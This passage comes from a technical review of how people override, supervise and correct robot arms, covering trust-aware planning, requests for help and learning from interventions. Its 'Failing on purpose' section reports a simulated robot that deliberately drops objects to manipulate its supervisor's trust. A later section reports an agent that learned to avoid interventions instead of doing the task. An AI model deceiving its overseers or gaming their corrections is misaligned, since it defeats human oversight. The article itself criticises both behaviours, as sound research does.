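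In the main study, 25 people used the interface with a robot that had a 15%, 30% or 45% chance of misplacing its grasp. The task took longer as errors became more common, but the only significant difference in workload was in frustration, between the lowest and highest error rates. Most people still preferred the interface to steering the robot with a gamepad, and only one switched to the gamepad at the highest error rate. White and colleagues measured workload and preference but didn't report how often people overrode the robot by cancelling an action unprompted. The window also appears only after a grasp has failed, which is early enough if the cup is still standing but too late if the robot has knocked it over.

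### From stopping the arm to steering it

Taking control of an arm is slower than stopping it. In the bolting study, an experienced operator took 3 to 10 seconds across 20 trials to go from stopping the robot to steering it with a stylus. An arm that kept moving at 10 cm/s during that time would travel 30 to 100 cm, so the supervisor has to stop it before she takes over.

Other supervisors would probably take longer than those 3 to 10 seconds, because the one operator had trained beforehand and knew that the task was to tighten the bolt by hand. The time also excludes noticing the problem. In a separate test with a wrongly located bolt, the researchers assumed that the operator would miss the mistake at first and spot it once the arm was moving.

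Research on automated driving has measured many takeovers, but the takeover times don't apply directly to robot arms. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input. A supervisor who overrides an arm gets no request, and her first input doesn't show that she is ready to steer it. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers with better situation awareness were faster to look up and to press the switch to take control. Situation awareness explained less about their slower, more deliberate responses.

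The operator's hand or controller is also rarely in the same position as the robot when she takes over. In the bolting system, she must turn the stylus until its orientation matches the tool's. *EgoWild2Dex* (2026) describes a robot that hands over control only when the remaining mismatch in the arm and hand is below a safety limit. In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026), motors keep the operator's device aligned with the arm while the robot works by itself, so she can switch with a single command.

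If the software immediately copied the position of the operator's hand, the robot would jump. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, using two robot arms with humanlike hands. When a robot hand is gripping a drill and the operator's hand is relaxed, copying her hand makes the robot loosen its grip. In their tests, this often made the robot drop the tool or release the drill's trigger.

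The usual solution is to copy only how far the operator has moved since she took over:

robot's command = robot's position at takeover + operator's movement since takeover

The first command then equals the robot's current position, so the robot doesn't jump. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) applies this rule to a robot hand that the operator controls with a glove, and *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) uses the same idea for an arm and a handheld controller.

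Li and colleagues developed a more elaborate version that also takes into account how the fingers and thumb meet. It reduced the average jump by 99.8% when the robot was holding a bread clip and, by their figures, by about 99.0% when it was holding a drill. They then tested how well people could work once they were in control, with ten trials per method:

| Method | Time to move the parts | Repeated grasps | Drill trigger pressed |
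|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the operator's hand position | 52.9 s | 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Copy only movement since takeover | 56.7 s | 9 | 8 of 10 |
| Li and colleagues' version | 42.8 s | 1 | 8 of 10 |

The simple rule makes the switch smoother, but people worked no better with it afterwards than when the robot copied their hand directly. One reason is that the operator's fingers no longer match the robot's, so when she pinches her fingers together, the robot's may not meet. Even the elaborate version did slightly worse on the trigger, which Li and colleagues attribute to small differences in how the fingers moved. Only two operators took part, and a difference of two trials in ten could easily be chance.

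Some systems hand control to the operator gradually. One set-up in *I3L* (2026) shifts from the robot's commands to the operator's over 2 seconds. If the blend applied to speed, an arm moving at 10 cm/s would travel another 10 cm after the supervisor tried to stop it. In the glass example, a supervisor who has used up all her time has no distance to spare, so a gradual handover needs a separate button that stops the arm at once.

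Delay still matters after the handover because it affects every correction the operator makes. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people who steered a mobile robot became significantly slower and less accurate when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. Steering an arm near a glass may be more sensitive to delay, since a small error can knock the glass over.

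A supervisor can also miss new problems while she concentrates on the one she is fixing. The only failure in the 20 bolting trials occurred when the arm collided with itself and the operator didn't realise, even though the screen showed the robot's full posture.

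## Can the robot prevent needless overrides?

A robot can account for the supervisor's likely reaction when choosing its next action, which the robots in the earlier sections mostly did not do. For example, it can leave the wine glass until she has seen it move something cheaper.

### Planning around trust

Both Chen and colleagues and Mangalindan and colleagues built robots that plan this way, using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A Markov decision process describes a series of choices in which each action earns points and changes the situation with known probabilities. It is partially observable because the robot can't directly observe part of the situation, in this case the supervisor's trust.

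The grocery robot starts with a belief b, its estimate of the probability that the supervisor's trust is high. At first b is 0.82. From the reliance rates of 94% at high trust and 43% at low trust, the robot then predicts that the chance of her letting it attempt a hard can is

0.43 + 0.51b

or about 85%. Next, the robot compares trying with asking for help, counting the points each should earn now and how each might change her trust in later trials. It acts, sees what happens and updates b. If the arm drops the can, b falls to 0.57 and the predicted chance of reliance on the next hard can falls to 72%. The robot never needs to ask her how much she trusts it.

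### Bottles first, glass last

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the robot could choose only the order in which it picked up the objects on a table. Their planner had it clear the three bottles first and leave the wine glass until last, because people rarely override the robot when it reaches for a bottle, and each success raises their trust. The researchers compared this robot with one that ignored trust and took the glass first, then the can of fish and then the bottles. Both robots always succeeded, so every override in these tests was needless.

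In an online experiment with 201 people, participants overrode the robot 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the fish when it started with the bottles. In an experiment with a real arm and 20 people, overrides fell by 71% for the glass and to zero for the fish. The teams' scores were also significantly higher in both experiments (p = 0.006 online and p = 0.004 with the real arm).

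The 71% figure is less precise than it sounds because each group had only ten people, with one glass per person. It must come from seven overrides in one group and two in the other. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The online experiment makes the result for the glass more convincing than it would be by itself.

The glass-first robot was also an unusually weak baseline. Its planner assumes that override rates stay the same throughout, so the order of the objects barely affects the score it predicts. It puts the glass, the most valuable object, first only because it discounts later points by 1% per step. A robot that chose the order at random would have reached the glass third on average, and people would probably have overridden it less than the glass-first robot.

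The experiments also don't show that the robot needed to infer anyone's trust. A fixed rule to start with whatever would do the least harm if dropped would produce the same order. Inferring trust could help when people differ a lot in how much they trust the robot, since it could start with the glass for someone who already trusts it, but the gain is small with five objects on the table.

Average trust over the whole task didn't differ clearly between the two groups. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because early successes raise trust more than late ones, so people who saw the robot manage the glass at the start gained a lot of trust. If so, the better order meant that people had more trust by the time the robot reached for the glass, but not more trust overall.

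Putting the easy objects first would reduce overrides just as well if the robot were bad with glasses. Three successes with plastic bottles are weak evidence of how an arm will handle a thin stem, and a supervisor who generalises from them could let the glass break. Because this ordering reduces both needed and needless overrides, whether it is good depends on how many of them were needless.

### Asking before the supervisor interrupts

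The grocery robot couldn't change the order of its work, but it could ask for help. With the planner that Mangalindan and colleagues computed, the robot never asks for help on an easy shelf, and it asks on a hard one when b is below about 0.73.

That threshold follows from a single trial. A hard attempt earns 1.25 points on average if the supervisor lets it run and nothing if she overrides it, while a request earns 1 point. The two choices are equal when

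1.25 × (0.43 + 0.51b) = 1

which gives b ≈ 0.73. The full planner also weighs points far into the future, yet it arrives at the same number, so building trust for later seems to add very little. One reason is that high trust isn't worth much in this game. A robot with a trusting supervisor earns 1.25 × 0.94 = 1.18 points on average by trying a hard can, only 0.18 more than it would get by asking. Asking also hardly builds trust any faster than trying does. At the threshold, the model puts the chance of high trust after the trial at 76% if the robot asks and 73% if it tries.

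The policy can make the robot ask for help often. Suppose the arm fails on the first hard can, so that b drops to 0.57. The robot then asks for help with the next four hard cans before b climbs back above 0.73, even if nothing goes wrong on the easy shelves in between. On average, the arm would have succeeded with three of those four, so those requests are needless. Each one requires the supervisor to take a turn at the joystick, just as a needless override does.

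The robot starts trying again only because the model assumes each request has a 13% chance of restoring low trust. The evidence for that figure is weak, as an earlier section explained. If the true figure were zero and the planner used it, b would stay at 0.57 and the robot would ask for help with every hard can for the rest of the session.

### Where did the extra points come from?

Mangalindan and colleagues tested the policy on new participants and analysed data from 18 of them. Each person supervised the trust-aware robot and a baseline robot that ignored trust, in random order, with 20 easy and 20 hard trials per robot. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the baseline (p = 0.0007).

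The baseline robot never asked for help because a hard attempt was worth 1.02 points at the usual override rate, while a request for help was worth 1. If people in the first experiment had overridden 20% of hard attempts instead of 18.48%, an attempt and a request would have been worth the same.

The policy seems unlikely to have produced a gain of 15 points. By the researchers' own estimates, the baseline should average 20 × 2.79 + 20 × 1.02, or about 76 points. A robot that always tried and that nobody overrode would average about 81. The trust-aware robot can't be expected to beat that, because its requests earn less than attempts that nobody overrides. Under the model, the expected gain is therefore at most 5 points.

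Luck could explain part of the rest. Because successes are random and a failure scores 7 points lower than a success, one person's score varies by about 15 points either way even if she never intervenes, and the median of 18 people could easily be off by 4. The new participants may also have overridden the baseline robot more often than the first group did. The researchers report that the trust-aware robot had fewer overrides and collected more objects by itself, but they don't give the numbers. The increase in objects collected is surprising, because the robot gives up an attempt with every request, and even with a distrustful supervisor the arm collects about a third of the hard cans it tries.

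The robot's policy also depends largely on the researchers' decision to give a request 1 point more than an override, although the supervisor picks up the can by joystick in both cases. If both had earned the same score below 1.25 points, trying would have been the better choice at every level of trust and the robot would never have asked. With an override worth zero, trust affects the robot's choice in the single-trial calculation only if a request earns between 0.54 and 1.18 points. Below that range the robot never asks, and above it the robot asks on every hard shelf.

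A request from the robot has advantages over an override. The robot has already stopped, so the supervisor doesn't have to judge the attempt or hurry, and most people in the tunnel experiment said they would rather be asked. But the experiment assumed these advantages were worth a third of a successfully collected can and didn't measure their value.

People also reported more trust after working with the trust-aware robot, with an average rating of 50.7 compared with 44.9 after the baseline (p = 0.034). This would fit with the robot seeming sensibly cautious because it asked for help. However, two of the 14 questions were about how often the robot would provide feedback and communicate with people, and a robot that asks for help should do better on those however well its arm works. The higher scores could also have made people more positive about the robot.

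### Asking a busy supervisor

A request for help may be more useful than an override to a supervisor who has other work. In the experiment with the moving ball, students could finish tracking the ball before picking up the joystick if the robot asked for help, but they always lost the tracking points if they overrode it. Mangalindan and Srivastava designed a policy for this situation that plans five trials ahead. The robot never asks for help on easy shelves. On hard ones, it asks whenever tracking engagement drops below 5 out of 10, and otherwise only when trust is low. The more engaged the person is with the ball, the less trust the robot needs before it tries on its own.

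Five people tested the new policy. They overrode the robot 16 times, compared with 23 times when the robot always tried by itself, and the median score was 65.75 instead of 57. Most of them scored higher with the new policy.

A robot that asks for help more often makes fewer attempts that people could override, so the drop in overrides doesn't show that people became more willing to rely on the arm. If nearly all the overrides were at hard shelves, asking for help with about a third of the hard objects would alone have reduced overrides from 23 to 16. The five people would then have taken over about 40 times, counting requests, instead of 23. A fair test of such a policy would include counts of both requests and overrides, and of how many of each were needless.

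### Failing on purpose

Sometimes the robot should aim to be overridden. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that would drop the wine glass 90% of the time. Letting it try the glass loses 7.8 points on average, so the supervisor should take over, but a supervisor who trusts the robot may not.

In one simulation, the robot could fail deliberately with any object, and the reward for a bottle was cut from 1 point to 0.3, so dropping one lost little reward. The robot first reached for the can of fish to see what the person would do. If she took the can herself, her trust was probably already low, and the robot moved on to the glass without failing on purpose. If she let it continue, the robot deliberately dropped the bottles to lower her trust and reached for the glass last, when she was likely to step in.

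This planner averaged −1.36 points over 10,000 simulated runs, while one designed to maximise trust averaged −1.65. The trust-maximising planner started with the glass, since people trust the robot least at the beginning and a failure then does the least damage to their trust. The comparison shows that a robot can do worse by trying to maximise trust. It doesn't show how much the deliberate failures contributed, because the two planners also differed in their goals. The people were also simulated from the fitted model, so nobody knows how real supervisors would react to a robot that dropped three bottles in a row.

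The obvious objection is that the robot is manipulating the supervisor. It stages failures to mislead her about what it can do, and the plan works only if she believes they are real. Chen and colleagues assume that people won't expect the robot to deceive them. If a supervisor learned that some failures were staged, she could no longer tell what any failure meant.

The supervisor doubts the robot just before it would have broken the glass, but only because she wrongly believes it handles bottles badly. A defender could reply that her view is still more accurate where it matters. But if she remembers the false belief, she may override the robot on bottles tomorrow, even though it handles them well.

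Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found a related problem in simulation. When their robot assumed that a distrustful person would do the opposite of what it suggested, it lowered the person's trust to exploit this. To prevent this, they proposed rewarding the robot for gaining trust. The reward would also discourage staged failures, but it would push the robot to gain trust whether or not it deserved it, and that goal did worse in Chen and colleagues' table-clearing experiment.

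A simpler solution is for the robot to warn the supervisor when it expects to fail. The planner had to drop bottles because it had no other way to communicate. Chen and colleagues note that their arm couldn't speak, and their simulated robot had to pick up every object until someone cleared the table. A robot that could say "I will probably drop this glass", or leave the glass for the person, would avoid the expected loss of 7.8 points without staging a failure. If it handled everything else successfully without intervention, it would earn 2.9 points. The grocery robot already had a message window that could display such a warning.

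Honest warnings are harder to get right on a real robot, because it has to estimate its chance of failure. The simulated robot had the correct rate from the start. A supervisor who hears "90% sure" before several failures will stop listening. None of these experiments compared openly stating confidence with following a trust-aware policy.

### Can a robot tell when it needs help?

Recent work on manipulators has focused on this estimate. In this work, the robot asks when it is unsure of the task or its own actions, regardless of what the supervisor thinks of the robot.

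In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) had a real arm put a cup into one of two bins. Before acting, the robot generates ten possible movements, predicts how each would end and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, then scores each outcome against the instruction and also scores an extra option, "none of the above". Every option that scores above a cut-off goes on a shortlist. If the shortlist contains only one movement, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks the person what she meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks her to take over.

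The researchers set the cut-off with conformal prediction, a method that uses examples with known answers to control how often the right answer gets left out. They used 80 examples and aimed to keep every right answer on the shortlist at least 85% of the time. To avoid needless requests, the scores must also be informative, because a robot that shortlisted everything would always meet that target but would always ask for help.

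These are the results for 40 trials, half with clear instructions and half with ambiguous ones:

| Robot | Succeeded | Warranted request | Needless request | Failed without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method without calibration | 26 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Calibrated method | 30 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Calibrated method after training on corrections | 34 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Calibration reduced both kinds of error, mostly when instructions were ambiguous. After further training, the robot succeeded more often but no longer asked for help when it was going to fail, so a supervisor who had learned to wait for its requests would have missed six failures instead of three. With so few trials, that difference could be due to chance.

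Yuan and colleagues also compared requests with overrides. In the cup task, a person who watched and stepped in whenever she saw fit controlled the arm for 10% of the time steps on average, compared with 6% when the robot decided when to ask. On a harder task, inserting a block into a hole, the figures were 6% with overrides and 5% with requests. Each question to the person counts as one step in these figures, which leave out the effort of watching. Requests probably save more effort by removing the need to watch than by reducing the time spent in control.

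Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, looked for signs of trouble inside the model that controls the arm. Their model produces each movement as a string of tokens, much as a language model produces text, and assigns probabilities to the alternatives. A small second model reads how uncertain these choices are and decides whether the robot should ask for help. The researchers labelled each step of recorded runs according to whether the planned action would help the task along, then checked the requests against those labels:

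| Method and setting | Requests that were needless | Needed requests that were missed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled steps, familiar scenes | 20% | 22% |
| Trained on labelled steps, changed scenes | 27% | 57% |
| Trained only on whether each run succeeded, familiar scenes | 15% | 82% |
| Conformal prediction from average uncertainty, familiar scenes | 68% | 18% |

The researchers designed the conformal method to miss no more than 20% of the cases where the robot needed help. It met that target, but two-thirds of its requests were needless. The method trained on labelled steps balances missed cases and needless requests much better in an unchanged scene, but it misses more than half the cases when objects move or new ones appear, which is also when the arm is most likely to fail.

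"Needless" means something slightly different here than it does for overrides. A step that doesn't help the task along may still be part of a run that succeeds, and Karli and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are subjective. A better way to check whether a request was needless is to let the robot continue without help from the moment it asked. *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026) did this with a simulated robot that asks an AI model for help instead of a person. The researchers saved the simulation at the first request in each episode and ran it from there five times without help. On one set of simple tasks with different objects, the robot asked for help in 38% of episodes but succeeded in 95.79% of the unaided continuations, so nearly all of those requests were needless.

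The requests made more sense on a set of longer tasks, where the robot asked in 62% of episodes. Even there, it succeeded in 68.67% of the continuations, so it would usually have managed alone. Astra didn't act on every request. Across all the tasks, the robot succeeded in 33 of 65 continuations from the points just before Astra stepped in. The researchers think the robot asked too often on the simple tasks partly because its training data contained too many failures.

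How often a robot asks for help depends heavily on where its designers set the cut-off, so *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* recommends reporting intervention figures together with details of the detector and the data used to calibrate it. The right cut-off depends on the consequences, just as it does for an override. For example, designers should accept more needless requests from a robot that handles glass than from one that handles sealed bottles.

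A robot that can predict its own failures has less need to model the supervisor's trust. Suppose it can detect the warning sign from the earlier invented example. After the sign, an attempt loses 1 point on average if the supervisor lets it run, so the robot should ask, regardless of how much she trusts it. Without the sign, an attempt is worth 2.46 points if she lets it run. Even a distrustful supervisor lets it run 43% of the time, so trying is worth 1.06 points, slightly more than the 1 point for asking. The robot should therefore try, and it no longer needs a trust threshold.

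Asking becomes worthwhile again if the robot is worse at spotting trouble. If the rates that Karli and colleagues found in changed scenes applied to whole attempts at the grocery shelf, an attempt without a warning would be worth only 1.83 points, and the robot should ask when b is below about 0.23.

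## What do robots learn from being overridden?

When a supervisor takes over, the software can record what she does and use it to retrain the robot. The robot can also learn by copying a person who does the whole task by remote control, which is called behavioural cloning. The weakness of this method is that skilled demonstrators rarely make mistakes. A robot trained this way with a 1% chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps would finish without one only 37% of the time. After a mistake, it is in a position that no demonstration covered, so it is more likely to make another. The robot can learn what to do in those positions from overrides, because its own mistakes led there.

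### One round of training

In a round of training at the grocery shelf, the arm might reach for a can and drift towards the obstacle. The supervisor takes the joystick, steers the gripper back into line and returns control to the robot. The software saves the camera images and her commands while she is in control, adds them to the demonstrations and retrains the robot on everything collected so far. The retrained robot makes different mistakes, which the supervisor corrects in the next round.

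*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) calls this "human-gated" learning because the person decides when to take over and when to hand back control. DAgger, the older method it builds on, makes a weighted random choice at every moment about whether the person or the robot is in control. *HG-DAgger* argues that this constant switching makes the machine seem slow to respond, so people steer differently and the robot learns from worse examples.

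Kelly and colleagues tested human-gated training on driving, not on arms. A real car had to weave between simulated parked cars, and each trained version drove about a kilometre. The car trained only on demonstrations left the road six times and had one collision. With DAgger it left the road once and had one collision, and with human-gated training it did neither. The three methods used roughly the same amount of human data, so the results suggest that where the data comes from matters. However, a difference of one collision and one road departure is too small to show that human-gated training is better than DAgger, and Kelly and colleagues treat the road test as only a rough indication. They also warn that human-gated training doesn't suit tasks where people can't spot and react to danger quickly.

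### Who decides when to collect a correction?

In robot-gated collection, the robot decides when to hand over control. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), it does so when a situation is unfamiliar or risky. The robot detects unfamiliar situations by training several versions of itself and checking how much their proposed movements differ. It treats a situation as risky when it estimates that it is unlikely to finish the task. The designers choose roughly how often the robot should ask for help, such as at 1% of time steps, and the software sets the cut-offs to match.

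Hoque and colleagues compared this with human-gated collection on two tasks. A simulated arm had to thread a ring over a peg, and a real surgical robot had to route a cable around four pegs. The middle two columns are averages over the training episodes that succeeded:

| Task and who decided | Takeovers per episode | Time steps under human control | Later successes without help |
|---|---|---|---|
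| Ring, person | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 |
| Ring, robot | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 |
| Cable, person | 1.55 | 13.9 | 10 of 15 |
| Cable, robot | 1.42 | 15.2 | 12 of 15 |

The researchers conclude that the robot chose moments at least as informative as those a person would choose. The ring results don't show this, because the robot-gated version kept the person in control for about twice as long and so had more corrections to learn from. On the cable task, the two versions had similar amounts of human data, but their results differed by only two trials.

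Letting the robot decide when to ask for help isn't an advantage by itself. In an earlier robot-gated method, the robot asked whenever it predicted its movement would differ from the person's, which interrupted people almost four times per episode on the ring task. The robot then succeeded in 24 of 100 trials, the same as one trained only on demonstrations. A small difference in movement can ruin the task when the ring is right above the peg, even though a large one may not matter while the gripper is in open space.

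Robot gating, in which the robot decides when to ask for help, spares people from having to watch. In one study, 10 people each supervised three simulated arms. The arms completed an average of 9.2 insertions per session when they asked for help, and 5.1 when the person had to watch all three and decide when to step in. In the sessions where the arms asked for help, people also played a memory game between requests.

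But robot gating also loses some information. A supervisor who watches the arm and does nothing may be satisfied with what it is doing, whereas her inaction isn't evidence of that if she is only waiting for the arm to request help.

### What can a robot infer from silence?

The original form of human-gated learning saves data only while the person is in control, so it doesn't use the periods when the supervisor lets the robot act. Expert Intervention Learning, which Spencer and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses those periods as a sign that the robot's situation and action are good enough. It uses an override as a sign that the actions just before it were not.

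Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, instead model the decision to step in. A supervisor usually has to decide before she sees the robot's next movement, so in their model she compares what she would do with what she expects the robot to do. The probability that she overrides it is

Φ(value of her own action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

where c is the effort of stepping in. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. At 0 it gives 50%, at 2 about 98% and at −2 about 2%.

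Their example is a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. The numbers below are invented. The supervisor's own action is worth 2 points, and so is the robot's if it misses the jar. Knocking over a glass jar is worth −4 points, and knocking over a plastic one is worth 0. If she thinks the robot has a 50% chance of hitting the jar, its action has an expected value of −1 for glass and 1 for plastic. If c is 1, she overrides with probability Φ(2) for the glass jar and Φ(0) for the plastic one.

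Silence is useful evidence only if she would have stepped in had she been worried. The last column of the table shows how many times likelier silence is when she expects the robot to steer clear than when she expects a 50% chance of a hit:

| Situation | Override if she expects a 50% chance of a hit | Override if she expects it to steer clear | Strength of silence as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass jar, c = 1 | 98% | 16% | 37 |
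| Plastic jar, c = 1 | 50% | 16% | 1.7 |
| Glass jar, c = 3 | 50% | 0.1% | 2.0 |

Silence near the glass jar is therefore strong evidence that she expects no trouble, while silence near the plastic one is very little evidence of that. The last row could describe a supervisor who is busy with something else, whose silence is weak evidence even when the jar is glass.

Training adjusts two models at once, the robot's policy and an estimate of what the supervisor expects, until together they predict well when the supervisor did and didn't step in. A real arm that had learned from 120 demonstrations still couldn't fit an octagonal block through a hole. After four rounds of three attempts each, this method raised its success rate to 80%, while the comparison methods barely improved it. Korkmaz and Bıyık also tested the override model with 10 people, who were in control around 30–40% of the time.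 The model predicted when they would step in better than a neural network trained to classify overrides did.

Their simulation results are less persuasive, because the simulated supervisors followed the same equation that the method assumes. The researchers also set c by hand. If they set it too low for a busy supervisor, the robot will take her silence as stronger approval than it is. Her silence also depends on what she expects the robot to do, and her expectation may be wrong. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that they assume people have an accurate picture of the robot.

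### Learning only to avoid overrides

*RLIF* (2023) uses the person's decision to step in as the training signal and ignores the content of the correction. The robot receives a penalty when the person takes over and nothing at other times, and learns to avoid the penalty. It can become better than the person because it doesn't copy her movements.

A robot can also learn the wrong lesson from being overridden. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained a simulated spacecraft to land while a supervisor stopped it whenever it came down too fast near the ground. With the method from *RLIF*, the spacecraft learned to avoid being stopped by staying away from the ground. Similarly, a robot arm could avoid being overridden by never reaching for the wine glass.

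How far this goes wrong depends on how much the overrides reveal about the task. If the supervisor steps in whenever the robot departs from the best action, it can avoid being overridden only by doing the task properly. But if she only prevents one kind of accident, many useless policies will also avoid overrides. Pronovost and colleagues therefore add a second penalty for moving too far from the robot's previous behavior, assuming that its earlier training taught it some of the task. In their experiments, this improved the robot's performance under a wide range of supervisors, most clearly when the overrides revealed little.

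### When the labels are wrong

Robots can learn the wrong things from overrides in at least three ways. A cautious supervisor may override good attempts, a distracted one may let bad attempts pass, and one who steps in late may cause the robot to treat the wrong movement as the mistake.

In the invented example with the warning sign, 15 of the supervisor's 35 overrides are needless. A method that penalises overrides would punish the robot for those 15 good attempts. Needless overrides do less harm to human-gated learning because it only copies what she does after taking over, which may be good even if the override wasn't needed.

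A distracted supervisor instead misses failures. If she sees only half of the attempts, 15 failures pass without an override, and a method that treats the lack of an override as approval would count them as good. This error is easier to fix than a needless override because the can ends up on the floor, which shows that the attempt failed and lets the software relabel it.

Late overrides cause the most trouble for methods that look at a fixed period before the override. Suppose the software labels the last second before an override as bad and everything earlier as good, and the arm grips a can badly at 5 seconds. The grip gets the right label if the supervisor steps in at 5.5 seconds, but if she waits until 7 seconds, the software labels the grip as good and the lift that followed as bad. Methods that estimate how promising each situation is can attribute some of the failure to the grip, but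 they need more examples when the delay varies.

*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the timing of interventions varies. Two operators each watched 100 videos of a robot arm failing at 52 tasks, five times per video, and marked when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. The second operator was less consistent, with 39% of marks differing by 20–50 frames and 13% by more than 100 frames (over 3.3 seconds), which is long enough to put the blame on a completely different part of the movement.

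These figures come from only two people, who watched each video more than once and so had already seen the failure on later viewings. Reacting late also had no consequences for them. Every video showed a failure, so the test couldn't measure needless overrides.

Zhang and colleagues then designed a learning method for inconsistent timing. The robot estimates a range of possible scores for each movement, rather than a single expected score, and prefers movements whose worse outcomes are still acceptable. On a simulated task with several boxes, it succeeded 94% of the time, well ahead of the method from *RLIF*. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, its success rate passed 90% within an hour of training.

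It is less clear that the method succeeds because it copes with inconsistent people. The researchers didn't vary how consistent the supervisors were. Removing only the cautious choice of movements lowered the success rate by 13.4%, compared with 30.7% for removing only a change to how the robot learns from its rare successes. The simulations also used people only to decide when to step in, while trained software made the corrections.

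### Corrections in current robots

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence used corrections to improve a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. Their robot folds laundry, makes espresso and assembles cardboard boxes.

The robot first learns from demonstrations and then practises. People record whether each attempt succeeded, and an expert watches some attempts and can take over. A second model learns to predict how much longer the robot needs to finish, and the software uses these predictions to mark each movement as better or worse than expected. The robot trains on all its movements with these marks, and at work it is told to produce the better kind, so it can learn from failures without copying them.

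Corrections are an exception because the software always marks them as good. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if the experts always correct well, but they say that stepping in is disruptive and that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. Tests by Teegavarapu and colleagues also gave reason to doubt that a correction is always the better move, though the people in those tests may not have been as skilled as the experts.

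Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour for espresso and for the harder laundry task, and roughly halved the failures. Success rates rose above 90% on every task except the harder laundry. How much the overrides contributed is hard to tell:

| Task | Practice data per round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts, no corrections | Over 90% success, 50% more successes per hour |
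| One T-shirt, collar facing up | 600 attempts, no corrections | 97% success |
| Cardboard boxes | 600 attempts alone, 360 with corrections | About 90% success at folding and at labelling, twice as many boxes per hour |

The robot improved a lot on two laundry tasks without any corrections. Box assembly is longer and may have needed corrections, but the comparison doesn't include a robot that practised it without them. Amin and colleagues think corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself, while practice improves speed and finer details.

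The box figures also don't give an override rate, because the researchers collected 360 corrected attempts in each round regardless of how much the robot had improved. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the same method to a humanoid robot for shops, with an operator who steps in only when the robot behaves erratically or fails. A count of overrides would be more informative there, but it would still depend on when the operator thinks stepping in is necessary.

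### A better robot or a more trusting supervisor?

A falling override rate sometimes means the robot has improved. In the cable task with human-gated training, people took over 1.55 times per successful episode during training and 0.40 times afterwards. That drop alone doesn't show that the robot improved, but the trained robot also completed 10 of 15 trials without help, while one that had only seen demonstrations completed none.

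Higher trust alone could produce a similar fall in overrides. In Mangalindan and colleagues' model of the grocery task, supervisors override the same arm far less often on hard attempts once their trust is high. If the robot treats the absence of an override as approval, higher trust can even make the robot worse, because the supervisor lets more failures pass and the robot learns from them as if they were successes, while the override rate stays low.

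It helps to count the failures among the attempts she lets run. In the warning-sign example, suppose one robot improves so that it would fail on 10 of 100 hard attempts instead of 25, and the sign remains just as reliable. Another robot stays the same, but its supervisor starts to ignore about a quarter of the signs:

| | Overrides per 100 attempts | Failures among attempts left to run |
|---|---|---|
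| At the start | 35 | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Better robot | 26 | 2 of 74 (3%) |
| More trusting supervisor | 26 | 10 of 74 (14%) |

The override rate falls by the same amount in both cases, but failures become rarer in one and more common in the other. Comparing failure rates can distinguish the two cases only if someone records the failures, including those that nobody noticed at the time.

Testing the robot without a supervisor is more direct, but it may be too risky with glass or laboratory samples. Researchers can also switch at random between the old and new versions of the robot without telling the supervisor which one is running. If she can't tell them apart by some harmless habit, she trusts both equally, so a lower override rate for the new version must come from what it does.

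## How do overrides divide the work?

Each override moves part of a task from the robot to the supervisor. How much work she does depends on how often she steps in and on what the control arrangement already left to her.

Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li (2023), in *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 13 people use a real robot arm to sort three objects into coloured boxes under three arrangements. Under manual control, people steered the arm throughout with a handheld controller. Under what the researchers call shared control, people steered the arm close to an object or a box, then pressed a button to make the robot grasp or place the object. The person and the robot never moved the arm at the same time, so Sheridan and Verplank would have called this trading. Under supervisory control, the robot did the sorting while the person confirmed its actions and corrected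 its mistakes.

| | Manual | Shared | Supervisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 116 s | 83 s | 44 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 65 | 37 | 7 |
| Time spent looking at the relevant parts of the screen | 71% | 63% | 48% |

The robot made no mistakes in these trials, so they show supervisory control under the best conditions. In a second set of trials, the researchers built one to three errors into the robot's six actions. Supervisors usually left five or six actions to the robot and switched to manual control one to three times, depending on the number of errors, so most of these overrides were probably warranted. Seven of the 78 supervisory trials failed, compared with five of 78 under shared control, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

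The supervisors did well, but the task made errors easy to catch. They confirmed each grasp and placement, which gave them a chance to check, and every trial contained at least one error.

When errors were frequent, people disagreed about who should do the work. Five of the 13 preferred supervisory control and five preferred manual control, and some gave up on the robot for all but one or two of the six actions. Twelve people were more willing to use the robot's help if it missed a grasp than if it went for the wrong object, because going for the wrong object took longer to correct. Lin and colleagues didn't test manual control in these trials, so we can't tell whether the people who gave up on the robot lost time.

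### Experts with a robot that suggests movements

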